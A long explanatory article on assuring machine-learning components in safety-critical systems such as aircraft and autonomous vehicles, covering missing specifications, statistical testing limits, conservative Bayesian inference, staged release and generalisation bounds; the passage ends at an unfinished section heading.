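# Assurance evidence for machine-learning components that lack requirements and design documents

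## What does safety assurance normally rest on, and what does a learned model lack?

Safety assurance is the process of justifying confidence that a system will not fail in specified harmful ways more often than a stated rate. Aircraft, railways, nuclear plants and medical devices all undergo some form of it. Assessors do much of this work by reading artefacts, the records developers produce while building the system, rather than by observing the system in operation. Artefacts include requirements, design documents, reviews, source files and test results. Assessors judge whether these give good reason to believe that the system is sound.

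A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from a programmer's instructions. It may recognise runways or pedestrians very well, but an assessor may still lack most of the usual artefacts. Often the assessor can examine only the training data, and it is far from obvious how much confidence those data justify.

### Assuring conventional software

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) outlines the conventional assurance process in a form that fits most industries. A small piece of flight-control software, the logic that deploys an airliner's ground spoilers, can illustrate the process. Ground spoilers are wing panels that rise after touchdown and destroy lift, so that the aircraft's weight settles on its wheels.

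Safety assurance normally starts with hazard analysis. A hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. Analysts look for hazards by asking set questions, such as what might happen if an output is late, wrong or absent. For example, an aircraft's spoilers can cause a crash if they rise in flight, and the aircraft may not stop on the runway if they rise late on landing. Engineers change the design to remove or at least reduce each hazard, then repeat the analysis because the changes can introduce new hazards. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a fire-suppression system may itself fail.

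After some rounds of this, the engineers have a set of requirements that specify effects in the world without prescribing how to achieve them. For example, the spoilers must rise promptly after landing and must never rise in flight. The requirements also come with assumptions about the environment, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider often the hardest and most fault-prone part of the work.

Software can detect a landing only through sensors, so the specification has to define "on the ground" in terms of signals, such as the compression of the shock absorbers in the landing gear. An architecture then divides the system into components so that a fault in one does not spread to the others, and so that the critical ones stay few and simple. Programmers write the code, and testers check it against the requirements. Goodloe explains in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*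 that, for the most critical aviation software, the industry guideline DO-178C requires tests that exercise every outcome of every decision in the code, and of every condition within a decision. Engineers must also show traceability, meaning that they can trace each step of the design back to the requirements and the safety analysis.

An assurance case ties these artefacts together in a structured argument. Its top claim might be that the spoilers will not deploy in flight more than once in a billion hours. Narrower claims support the top claim, and evidence such as test reports, reviews and proofs supports the narrower claims. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want each step to be deductive, so that the lower claims, if true, guarantee the one above, and they accept that this can require more evidence. Some industries do not write the argument out. DO-178C, for example, specifies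 activities to perform and evidence to produce but leaves the reasoning implicit (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018, *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*).

Testing alone cannot practically show that a critical system is reliable enough, because the required failure rates are so low that the tests would take many thousands of years. Examining the design gives a separate reason for confidence. A fault is a defect in a system, and a failure is an occasion on which the system behaves wrongly. If assessors have good grounds to believe that a system has few or no faults, they can conclude that it will rarely fail.

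### Intent, correctness and innocuity

Once engineers have shown that the requirements would make the system safe, Bloomfield and Rushby divide the remaining verification into three tasks.

The first is intent, which means the specification must be correct and complete with respect to the requirements, given the architecture and the assumptions about the environment. To check this, an assessor needs the specification, the requirements and the assumptions in writing.

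A landing at Warsaw on 14 September 1993 shows how intent can fail. A Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed fast, in heavy rain and with a tailwind. Its right landing gear touched the runway 770 metres past the threshold, and its left gear touched nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Until then the spoilers and thrust reversers stayed locked, because the logic that released them depended on compression of the shock absorbers, according to the accident report on the University of Bielefeld's website. The wheel brakes depended on a different signal, a wheel speed equivalent to 72 knots, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-211 D-AIPN, Tuesday 14 September 1993*. The aircraft did not stop on the runway, and two people died. Speed and weather contributed, but the nine-second delay in releasing the spoilers and reversers came from how the designers had translated "on the ground"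 into sensor readings, and no coding error is needed to explain it. Anyone with the specification could find the rule and see that a light, one-sided touchdown did not satisfy it.

Code is correct if it does what its specification says. For example, the program must release the spoilers when, and only when, the specified signals are present. To check this, the assessor needs the specification and an implementation that people can read or that tools can analyse against it.

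Innocuity means that any part of the implementation that does not derive from the requirements has no unacceptable impact. Software libraries are the standard example, since a program that needs only a few trigonometric functions still includes the whole library. Traceability is the artefact that matters here, because somebody can use it to find and examine code with no link to a requirement.

The three names come from the Overarching Properties, a proposed basis for approving aircraft equipment that grew out of a 2015 workshop of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, Holloway (2019) explains them informally as requiring that the product be specified properly, do the right things and do no wrong things. Holloway places intent a little earlier than Bloomfield and Rushby do, as a comparison between what the stakeholders want and the written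 record of it. Holloway also lists what must exist before anyone can demonstrate the properties: a record of the intended behaviour, defined failure conditions, a safety assessment, a record of the foreseeable operating conditions, an assigned level of rigour, and the implementation itself. Developers can choose how they arrive at the record of intended behaviour, but they must have one.

### The same tasks for an image classifier

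Supervised learning is the kind of training that developers most often propose for safety-critical uses. Engineers collect examples that pair an input with the right output, such as a photograph with the label "hummingbird". They then choose a type of model, usually a neural network, which calculates its output through layers of simple units controlled by adjustable numbers called weights. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) describes how a loss function measures the error on the examples and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce it. No one writes down how to tell one bird from another at any stage. Developers keep some examples out of training, which *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) separates into validation data, for tuning the model,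 and test data, for evaluating the result. The aim is generalisation, which means correct behaviour on inputs that were not in the training data.

Engineers can state the intent of a learned model fairly well as requirements, but not as a specification. Ashmore and colleagues observe that engineers can derive requirements for a classifier of British road signs from those of the self-driving car that will use it, and Bloomfield and Rushby think realistic hazard analysis is feasible for AI systems with specific functions, though it may need new methods. A requirement can refer to birds or road signs, but a specification has to describe the component's input, which for an image classifier is pixel values. Goodloe asks what would constitute a specification of a hummingbird or a cardinal, other than many gigabytes of examples. Goodloe calls what is missing an actionable specification, meaning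 a statement of correct behaviour precise enough to test, prove or check at run time. The Airbus designers could write a rule about shock absorbers, even though they got it wrong, but the classifier has no such rule.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study for the FAA, applies the Overarching Properties to a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line after touchdown. A small neural network takes a camera image, reduced to 8 by 16 pixels, and computes the aircraft's sideways position and heading relative to the runway. It outputs two numbers where a classifier outputs a label, but the assurance problem is the same. The upper requirements are fairly conventional. For example, the network shall compute the angle between the centre line of the aircraft and that of the runway. The requirement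 one level down, where a conventional project would set out the calculation, is that the training data must include all known non-adversarial variations in the input that can affect the output.

Paul and colleagues explain that for machine learning, the low-level requirements are analogous to the algorithm that the network has learned from its data. If the learned algorithm takes the place of the detailed specification, an assessor has nothing independent at that level to compare it with.

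Assessing correctness therefore loses one of its two inputs, and the other becomes hard to use. The code that runs a neural network is ordinary software that engineers can assure by ordinary means, but the network's behaviour depends on its weights. Alves and colleagues conclude that even full structural coverage of the code may yield little insight into whether the learned knowledge is correct or complete. Goodloe likewise finds that a coverage measure designed for networks, which requires testers to choose inputs until every artificial neuron has been active at least once, is easy to achieve and not very meaningful. The remaining option is to compare the network's outputs with labelled examples that the developers held back. This provides statistical evidence, with the same limits that testing has elsewhere.

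Innocuity is affected most, because showing it requires separating the wanted parts of an implementation from the unwanted ones, and the intermediate layers of a network do not divide up in this way. *Formal and Practical Elements* (2023) finds no way to map the parameters in those layers to requirements, so the two-way tracing that certification expects is not possible. Paul and colleagues accept this and instead ask engineers to identify every way in which the network could contribute to an unacceptable impact, and to mitigate each one with a requirement on the network or on the equipment that receives its output. This argument depends on the list of failure conditions being complete, which they concede is hard to prove for systems in real-world environments.

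Some engineers would say that a learned model does have requirements. Ashmore and colleagues hold that the training data encode them, so an assurance argument should be about the data. The disagreement is partly about words, because a dataset does specify the right output for each input in it, if the labels are right. (Bloomfield and Rushby note that another AI system often supplies the labels because the datasets are so large, which is a separate concern.) But a written requirement also covers cases that nobody listed, and a reader can inspect it for gaps. An engineer can read the short shock-absorber rule and ask about one-wheel landings. The runway network learned from 179,327 images, which nobody can inspect in the same way, and they don't specify what the output should be for images outside the set.

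### Rushby's statement of the problem, and "trust but verify"

Rushby's 2018 slides, *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, consider airliners in which an automated system would do much of a second pilot's work, so that one human pilot could sleep on long flights. Rushby argues that critical failures must be so rare that nobody can establish their rate by looking at failures alone. Assessors therefore also need confidence that there are no faults, and to get it they need requirements, a visible design and development artefacts. Machine learning provides none of these, "just the training data".

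This view is now common among aviation bodies. In a research plan on certifying AI, the FAA judges that current practice relies on low-level tracing of requirements and repeatable tests, an approach that is not feasible for many AI technologies. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), which write engineering standards for aviation, contrast data-driven systems with conventional designs, which humans make for other humans to read and audit.

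Rushby saw two ways to go on. One was to stop relying on the learned component and have a separate monitor check the behaviour of the system against explicit safety rules. The other was to rely on the training data after all, under the heading "trust but verify". That proposal needs three assumptions:

1. The model generalises correctly from its training data. Rushby called this "arguable" and went on regardless.
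2. The training data are adequately comprehensive, with no missing scenarios. This needs some way to measure comprehensiveness, and Rushby's comment was "Don't really know how to do this".
3. The current input is close to examples in the training data. A second, trustworthy learning system would check this at run time, and would also look out for adversarial inputs, which somebody has altered on purpose to mislead the model.

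For the check at run time, Rushby suggested using unsupervised learning, which finds structure in data without labels, to build a compact representation of the inputs seen in training. The check would then test whether a new input falls inside that representation. Alves and colleagues, in a report of the same year that Rushby co-wrote, call the idea promising and specify a simple and sound type of learner. The check could also compare results over time. If a camera system reports a stop sign in three successive images, then a birdcage, then a stop sign again, something is wrong with the birdcage report. In his slides, Rushby describes the scheme as a kind of run-time monitor and writes, "I've no evidence that it works, plan to try it".

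The assumptions depend on one another. If the data covered every scenario, every input in service would be close to some of the data, and the run-time check would have nothing to detect. The check is useful because nobody can establish the second assumption, that the data is complete. When a scenario is missing from the data, the check raises an alarm instead of letting an error pass unnoticed, which helps if the system can then do something safe. But it offers no protection where the first assumption fails, because there the output is wrong even though the input resembles the data.

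Results for the runway networks show both kinds of problem. Paul and colleagues report the average squared error of several versions, each trained on simulated images from different lighting conditions. A network trained only on morning images had an error of 2.3 on new morning images and 103.4 on night images. Night was a scenario missing from its training data, and an input check might well have flagged it. A network trained on all four conditions, with night images making up about a quarter of its training data, still had an error of 15.7 at night, compared with 2.7 under overcast skies. An input check of Rushby's kind would have been less likely to flag night images for this network, because it had been trained on similar ones.

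The first assumption was no more secure seven years after the slides. In the 2025 revision of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby describe it as a hope that a system that works on its training examples will work on all similar ones, and they find "no strong methods to guarantee this".

### Artefacts that are absent, withheld or unreadable

When assessors complain that a learned component comes without artefacts, they may mean quite different things, and the remedy depends on which.

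Some artefacts never existed for a learned model. Nobody wrote a specification of a hummingbird, and no design document explains why a particular weight has its value, because a training algorithm set it and no engineer had a reason for it. Pressing the developer for more paperwork won't help, because somebody would have to create the missing documents afterwards, if that is possible at all.

Other artefacts exist, but the assessor cannot get them. Developers increasingly build applications around large language models trained by another company. They then cannot rely on careful selection of training data, which Bloomfield and Rushby regard as some basis for assurance in a custom-built model. The supplier may still have the original data and training records, in which case the obstacle is commercial or legal. That obstacle is older than machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby liken their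 own approach, which places little trust in the learned component, to methods that engineers developed for commercial off-the-shelf software and for "software of uncertain pedigree".

An assessor with full access to a network can print out all its weights and recompute any output, but nobody can read the weights as a design, the way an engineer reads source code and sees what it will do in a case that no test has covered. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge recent progress in associating learned concepts with particular clusters of artificial neurons, but judge it "still some way from the understanding required for assurance".

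One component can have all these problems. Suppose a manufacturer buys a general vision model and adapts it to a runway camera. The manufacturer has no specification for what a runway looks like in pixels, the supplier does not share the original training data, and the weights are opaque even to the supplier. If the supplier did share the data, the assessor would still have neither a specification nor a readable design.

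## Can testing and operating experience replace the missing evidence?

An assessor can test a learned component without a specification or a readable design. Testing requires only realistic inputs, a way to know the right output for each, and a count of the failures. Operating experience gives the same kind of evidence in larger amounts. This evidence can be enough if failures only have to be fairly rare, but it isn't enough for the most critical systems, for arithmetical reasons that apply to any software, learned or not.

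### What a run without failures shows

Suppose that a component has the same unknown probability p of failing each time it is used, and that one use does not affect the next. Engineers call each use a demand, which might be a flight, a mile of driving or a single image. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 successes in a row, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is therefore about 0.003, meaning that a component with a higher failure probability would have passed the test less than one time in twenty.

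Regulators often want instead to predict whether the system will get through its next period of operation. The prediction depends on what the assessor believed about p before the test. If the assessor starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after n successes the chance of another m successes is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). When m equals n, this is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. Bloomfield and Rushby use this fifty-fifty rule, which goes back to Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. By this rule, a year without failures supports only even odds of a second year without failures.

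Both results hold only if the test resembles real use. Testers must draw their inputs at random from the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs the system meets in use. They also need a reliable way to judge every output, and reason to think the future will be like the past. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this very demanding even when the target is a modest one failure in a thousand demands.

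Some learned components could still meet a target of about that size. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a camera system that must recognise stop signs on German public roads. The system may miss at most 0.2% of them, and the assessor wants 99.99% confidence that it meets this limit. When tested on 100,000 representative and correctly labelled images of stop signs, the system passes if it misses fewer than 149.

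Kläs and colleagues then drop the assumption that the car stays within the conditions the test represents. The car might cross into France, or Germany might redesign its signs. They assume the system always fails outside the intended conditions, because nobody can test representatively for everything that might happen there. If 0.05% of uses fall outside, the test has to support a bound of about 0.15% instead of 0.2%. If 0.2% of uses fell outside, no test result could meet the target. Estimating this share depends partly on expert judgement.

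### A billion hours, or 275 million miles

Airliner rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the operational life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 10^8 to 10^9 flights and convert the requirement into a rate of about one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, an assessor would need three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies of the system running day and night would take more than three centuries.

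According to Rushby's slides, developers can feasibly test for about 100,000 hours. Testing for that long without a failure gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 per 100,000 hours, which is 30,000 times the target. With a uniform prior, the chance of then operating for a billion hours without a failure is about 1 in 10,000.

The problem also applies to road vehicles. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, asked how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. US roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. According to Strigini's (2021) summary, the study found that 95% confidence would require 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 vehicles 12.5 years of non-stop driving at 25 miles per hour. The distance is 3 divided by the human death rate.

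Estimating the death rate takes far longer than putting an upper bound on it. GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, reports that, according to RAND, estimating it to within 20% of the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. An estimate that precise requires observing about 96 deaths. Matching human drivers may not satisfy the public. Bloomfield and Rushby find it plausible that the target should be 100 or even 1,000 times better, and showing a hundredfold improvement would take 27.5 billion miles without a death.

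### What the missing artefacts would have justified

Aircraft are certified, and their safety record is good. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, explain that Western civil aviation regulators do not ask for a statistical demonstration for design faults, but accept evidence that developers followed thorough practices, such as those in DO-178C. The UK's nuclear regulator asks for evidence of good production and for independent checks that include statistical testing, though usually for systems with less extreme individual targets.

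Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, turn the inference from few faults to few failures into a formula for survival:

p_srv(n) = p_nf + (1 − p_nf) × (1 − p_F|f)^n

Here n is a number of independent demands, and p_srv(n) is the probability that the software survives all of them without failing. The probability that the software is nonfaulty, p_nf, is an assessor's degree of belief, based on evidence, that it contains no fault that could cause the kind of failure in question. The probability that faulty software fails on a given demand is p_F|f. Nonfaulty software always survives, and faulty software survives all n demands with probability (1 − p_F|f)^n.

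Suppose that a fault would cause one failure in 100,000 demands (p_F|f = 0.00001) and that the software has to survive 1,000,000 demands. If the software is faulty, its chance of surviving is about 0.00005. An assessor who is 90% confident that there is no fault can set p_nf to 0.9, which makes p_srv(n) about 0.9. An assessor with no such confidence has to set p_nf to 0, which leaves p_srv(n) at about 0.00005. p_srv(n) never falls below p_nf, however large n becomes.

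The missing artefacts matter because they would justify p_nf, the probability that the software has no faults. DO-178C sets 26 objectives for software at Level D and 71 at Level A, the most critical. According to Rushby and colleagues, the extra work is meant to make assessors more confident that there are no faults. An assessor can do little of that work for a learned component. Tests cannot replace it, because software with a very rare fault will usually give the same test results as software with none.

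Nobody has measured p_nf well, even for conventional software. Rushby and colleagues suggest asking certifiers to imagine 100 systems that met a given set of objectives and estimate how many would ever fail because of flawed low-level requirements. They also suggest counting the systems in service that have never failed this way, but concede that both methods have weaknesses.

For many learned components, the evidence shows that p_nf is 0. A classifier that mislabels 1% of its test images, for example, certainly has faults. Bishop and colleagues (2022) think assessors might plausibly believe that a very simple system has a failure probability of exactly zero, but generally not that an autonomous vehicle's control functions do. They propose that assessors could instead justify confidence that the failure probability is below some very small bound. This still requires evidence from outside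 the road tests, such as simulation and verification, and the bound limits what experience can add later. If the bound is 0.001, the calculated failure probability will not fall below 0.001, even after a billion demands without a mishap.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors who are confident that a system is fault-free must still consider what happens if they are wrong. Rushby points out that if they approve ten aircraft types, each with a 0.9 probability of being fault-free (p_nf), they should expect one of them to have faults. They then need to know how often a faulty system would fail, which nobody knows.

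Bayesian inference updates a prior belief using new evidence, and it normally requires a complete probability distribution for the unknown quantity. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2019) warn in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that when tests produce few or no failures, the conclusions depend heavily on the exact shape of that distribution. An assessor who picks a shape because it is mathematically convenient may get an answer that the evidence does not support.

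In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only beliefs that they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that there are no faults". The method then finds, among all the prior distributions consistent with those beliefs, the one that gives the most pessimistic prediction. That distribution places the remaining 10% of doubt on a fault that causes failures rarely enough to have escaped the tests but often enough to matter in service. A fault that caused frequent failures would have shown up in the tests, and one that almost never caused a failure would do little harm later.

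Bishop and colleagues (2022) calculate that if an assessor starts with 90% confidence that a system is fault-free, the system has at least a 94% chance of surviving five times as much operation as it has already survived. The uniform prior would give a chance of about one in six. Most of the improvement comes from the prior confidence. An assessor needs to start with 93% confidence that the system is fault-free to be 95% sure that it will survive ten times its past operation. An assessor who starts with 7% confidence can be 95% sure only that it will survive a further period one twenty-fifth as long as its past operation.

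*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), also by Zhao and colleagues, applies the method to RAND's problem. Bishop and colleagues (2022) report that the 275 million miles fall to 69 million if the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the vehicles are 100 times safer than the target. Driving those miles then raises the assessor's confidence that the vehicles meet the target from 90% to 95%. The reduction is useful, but an assessor with good grounds for the initial 90% would already have most of what a regulator wants.

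The same reasoning shows that a very strong safety claim adds little if there is any doubt about it. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) consider an assessor who is 99% sure that a failure happens at most once in a billion demands, and certain that it happens at most once in a thousand. The 1% of doubt contributes 0.01 × 0.001 to the risk, so the assessor can claim no better than about 1 in 100,000 for the next demand. Lowering the one-in-a-billion figure further would make no difference. Safe operation reduces the risk an assessor must assume, but slowly. An assessor who is 80% confident in a claim of 1 in 100,000 needs about 1,000 accident-free demands before believing even 1 in 10,000.

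In an example from Strigini (2025), a risk is claimed to be 1 in 10 million, but there is a 10% chance that the claim is wrong and the risk could be as high as 1 in 100. That doubt raises the overall risk to about 1 in 1,000. For a learned component, the doubt is larger and harder to estimate.

### Releasing a system in stages

According to Rushby's slides, even if the probability that the system has no faults (p_nf) is above 0.9, past operation must exceed about a tenth of the future operation it is meant to support. A billion hours in service would therefore require about 100 million hours of prior experience, far more than flight tests provide.

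Rushby and colleagues argue that certifiers do not in practice need so much at the outset. When an aircraft type enters service, the fleet is small, and certifiers need confidence for only, say, the first six months. If those months pass without a failure, they support confidence in the next six, when the fleet will be larger. Researchers call this bootstrapping. In Bloomfield and Rushby's illustration, the first year might involve 100,000 hours of operation. With the tenfold gain from conservative Bayesian inference, 10,000 hours of testing would suffice, which they call perfectly feasible.

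Bishop and colleagues (2022) work out how fast a fleet can grow under this scheme. Suppose past safe operation gives enough confidence for five times as much future operation. If the fleet stays the same size, one safe year covers the next five. If new vehicles join at a steady rate, total operation grows with the square of time, and one safe year covers only about 1.45 more (the square root of 6, minus 1). A sudden increase in production shortens this further. In one of their examples, production rises fourfold after five years, and the period for which confidence is high enough drops from 7.2 years to 4.5 and takes until year eight to recover.

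All this assumes no mishaps, and a single one removes the confidence the method has built up. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on, because an accident in the first 100,000 kilometres would be a strong warning about a vehicle that should have less than one per 100 million kilometres. It becomes unworkable later, because a large fleet of acceptably safe cars will eventually have accidents.

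Philip Koopman, who works on autonomous vehicle safety, has criticised bootstrapping. Bloomfield and Rushby report that he objects to it where the argument rests solely on tests and accumulating experience, but accepts it where there is justified prior confidence. They agree with him that the first users bear more risk than later ones, but reply that this risk is always tolerable and that operators then use the experience to reduce their estimate of it.

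That reply works for an aircraft system with a full set of artefacts. For a learned component without them, Koopman's objection still stands, because the assessor lacks the prior confidence that would justify bootstrapping. A developer who enlarges a fleet only because nothing has gone wrong so far is in nearly the same position as the assessor with the uniform prior, who has even odds of seeing another stretch of the same length without a failure.

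### What robotaxi mileage can show

Developers of autonomous vehicles commonly start small and expand. The conclusions an assessor can draw from the resulting mileage depend on the severity of the harm being assessed.

If a robotaxi fleet has driven 100 million miles with 40 injuries, an assessor has good evidence that its injury rate is lower than the human average. RAND's figures for human drivers are 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths over that distance, so luck is a very unlikely explanation for the difference in injuries. The same distance provides very little evidence about deaths, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as the average human driver would still have about a one-in-three chance of covering it without a death. At 275 million miles that chance falls to one in twenty. If there has been one death, the fleet needs about 435 million miles to provide evidence of a lower death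 rate as strong as 275 million miles without a death.

Assessors also need a fair human baseline. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, criticised comparisons that count only crashes in which the vehicle was mostly at fault, or only paid insurance claims. It also criticised comparing driving in low-risk conditions with averages that include high-risk ones. It added that a low overall rate can hide risks that matter to the public, such as negligent driving or the transfer of risk from one group to another.

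Bloomfield and Rushby describe an accident in San Francisco that shows how much a single event can matter. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a Cruise robotaxi, which then dragged the victim several yards. Cruise lost its licence to operate in the city, although its poor initial response probably contributed to this.

Someone replying in the same thread defended simple mileage calculations as a check on exaggeration. The calculations assume that nothing ever changes and that every mile counts, so a claim that fails even under those assumptions certainly does not hold in reality.

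Operating records may omit details that an assessor needs. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to let a self-driving car carry on or to intervene. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by letting a dangerous manoeuvre go ahead. They find that if the log doesn't record which kind of failure occurred, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even while trying to use the data cautiously. Judging the monitor's decisions afterwards is also difficult, because when it brakes and no accident follows, someone has to work out what would have happened without the braking.

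### Why a software update weakens the evidence

All the calculations so far assume a constant failure probability, but a software update may change it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) says that tests can support a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software, and that each version needs some road testing of its own. If the 100 million miles in the example were split equally among twenty versions, the current version has driven only five million. Even with no injuries, five million miles on their own give an upper bound of 60 injuries per 100 million miles, not far below the human figure of 77. For deaths, the upper bound is 55 times the human rate.

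Bishop and colleagues (2022) suggest that if a developer can convincingly demonstrate that an update has not reduced safety, assessors can treat the earlier version's miles as though the new version had driven them. For conventional software, engineers can examine what changed and what depends on it, but retraining may alter any of a network's weights, and nobody can tell from those changes how the network will behave. Bishop and colleagues also warn that repairs to a machine-learning system may not reduce its failure probability, which could just go up and down.

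*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a numerical example of how steeply earlier evidence could be discounted. The vehicle and its software stay the same, and only the season changes, from winter to summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, yet 1,000 failure-free scenarios from winter replace only about 120 new ones in summer. More winter driving eventually stops helping, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is as safe. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

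### Dividing the inputs into cells

An assessor who cannot wait for millions of miles after each update could instead test each new version intensively on data that developers already have. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) estimates the probability that a classifier mislabels a random input from its operational profile. Besides counting errors on held-out examples, as ordinary testing does, the method tests many inputs around each example and gives more weight to the regions that the system will meet more often.

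They demonstrate the method on a problem set by Siemens Mobility, in which each input is a point in a square and belongs to one of two classes. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the input space into cells so small that all the points in a cell should have the same correct label. The closest points of different classes in the Siemens data are about 0.004 apart, so they use cells 0.004 wide, which makes 250 × 250 of them.
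2. Estimate from the data how often inputs in operation will fall in each cell.
3. Sample random points in each cell and count how often the classifier gets them wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by the share of operation that falls in the cell, and add up the results.

Dong and colleagues report these figures for the Siemens data and two further artificial datasets:

| Dataset | Cells | Error on test set | Average error over cells | Error weighted by operational profile |
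|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens problem | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

The weighting makes a clear difference in the Siemens problem because inputs are common near the class boundary, where the classifier makes most of its mistakes. The gap between the weighted error and the test error is harder to accept. If the test points came from the operational profile, both errors would estimate the same quantity, yet the test error is nearly ten times higher for the sparse data. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to classifiers that give stable answers within small regions.

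The way Dong and colleagues label empty cells may also contribute. When a cell contains no data, they treat the classifier's most frequent prediction there as the correct label. If the classifier is wrong throughout such a cell, the method records no error. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the classifier performs very badly in some regions.

The published uncertainty figures are also inconsistent. For the Siemens problem, Dong and colleagues report an estimate of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5% upper bound of 0.004899. Their formula adds about two standard deviations to the estimate. The square root of the stated variance is 0.002, which would put the bound near 0.009. The published bound makes sense only if the stated variance is actually a standard deviation.

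Images make the method much harder to use, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in an input. The runway network described earlier takes images of only 8 by 16 pixels, but dividing each pixel's range of values into 250 intervals would produce a 307-digit number of cells. Dong and colleagues therefore use a second neural network to compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the operational profile in that smaller space, and test only a random sample of cells.

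Dong and colleagues tried this on two standard image collections, a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment, and a small wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs. Training the network to resist small hostile changes to its inputs lowered the estimated error in the first three cases. For the wheeled robot, the same kind of training cut a standard measure of detection accuracy from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the researchers warn that it may have made the robot less reliable.

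The full method rests on seven assumptions, and the paper concedes that some are hard to justify. One is that the estimates for different cells are independent. Another is that the dataset reflects the operational profile. The paper notes that it often doesn't, because developers usually collect similar numbers of examples of each class so that the model performs well on all of them. An assessor then has to reweight the data, using expert knowledge or records from similar products.

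## When is it justified to trust that a model generalises?

Rushby's "trust but verify" proposal starts from the assumption that a model generalises correctly from its training data. An assessor can replace part of that assumption with a calculation from statistical learning theory, the mathematics of learning from samples. The calculation gives an upper limit on the model's average error rate, which holds only while inputs in service come from the same source as the test inputs. Safety engineers worry mostly about rare cases and changed conditions, so the limit gives them less assurance than it may seem to.

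### True error and measured error

*Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) assumes that an unknown probability distribution generates examples, each an input paired with its correct label. It defines a classifier's true error as the probability that the classifier mislabels a new example from that distribution. The true error is unobservable, but developers can measure the share of a sample that the classifier mislabels. This share is the training error if the sample is the training data, and the test error if developers kept the sample out of training.

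The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's true error and its training error. A model that has only memorised its training examples has zero training error but a large gap. This is called overfitting.

Langford says he makes only one unverifiable assumption, that the examples come independently from the same distribution. A safety argument must also assume that operational inputs come independently from the same distribution as the training and test examples.

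### The held-out test bound

If the assumption holds, testing a classifier is like flipping a biased coin, with the true error as the chance of heads. Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading the flips can be. For m independent test items, the chance that the test error falls short of the true error by ε or more is at most exp(−2mε²). An assessor who accepts a risk δ of being misled can set this expression equal to δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, then:

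true error ≤ test error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. With 10,000 test items, the margin is the square root of 3/20,000, or about 1.2 percentage points. If a classifier gets 1% of those items wrong, its true error is at most 2.2%, with 95% confidence. The bound does not depend on the number of weights in the network or how developers trained it, so it applies even to an opaque model.

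Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose limit on the error rate when errors are rare. Langford recommends calculating the limit directly from the binomial distribution, which for 100 errors in 10,000 items gives about 1.2% instead of 2.2%. With no errors, this becomes the 3/n rule. Halving the Hoeffding margin takes four times as many items, and a margin of 0.01 percentage points would take 150 million.

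The items must also be independent, and images from a moving camera are not. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes a network that finds runways in camera images, developed at Xwing, an autonomous cargo aircraft company. Its test set of 3,488 real images would give a margin of 2.1 percentage points if the images were independent. But they come from only nine flights, and images from one landing share a runway, the weather and the light. If each flight counted as a single item, the margin would be 41 points. The right margin for errors per image lies somewhere between the two. But Xwing's target is at most one failure in 10,000 approaches, and nine flights include too few approaches to test that.

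Durand and colleagues keep all the images from each landing together, in either the training set or the test set. This stops near-copies of training images from appearing in the test set, but it doesn't make the test images independent of each other.

### Reusing the test set

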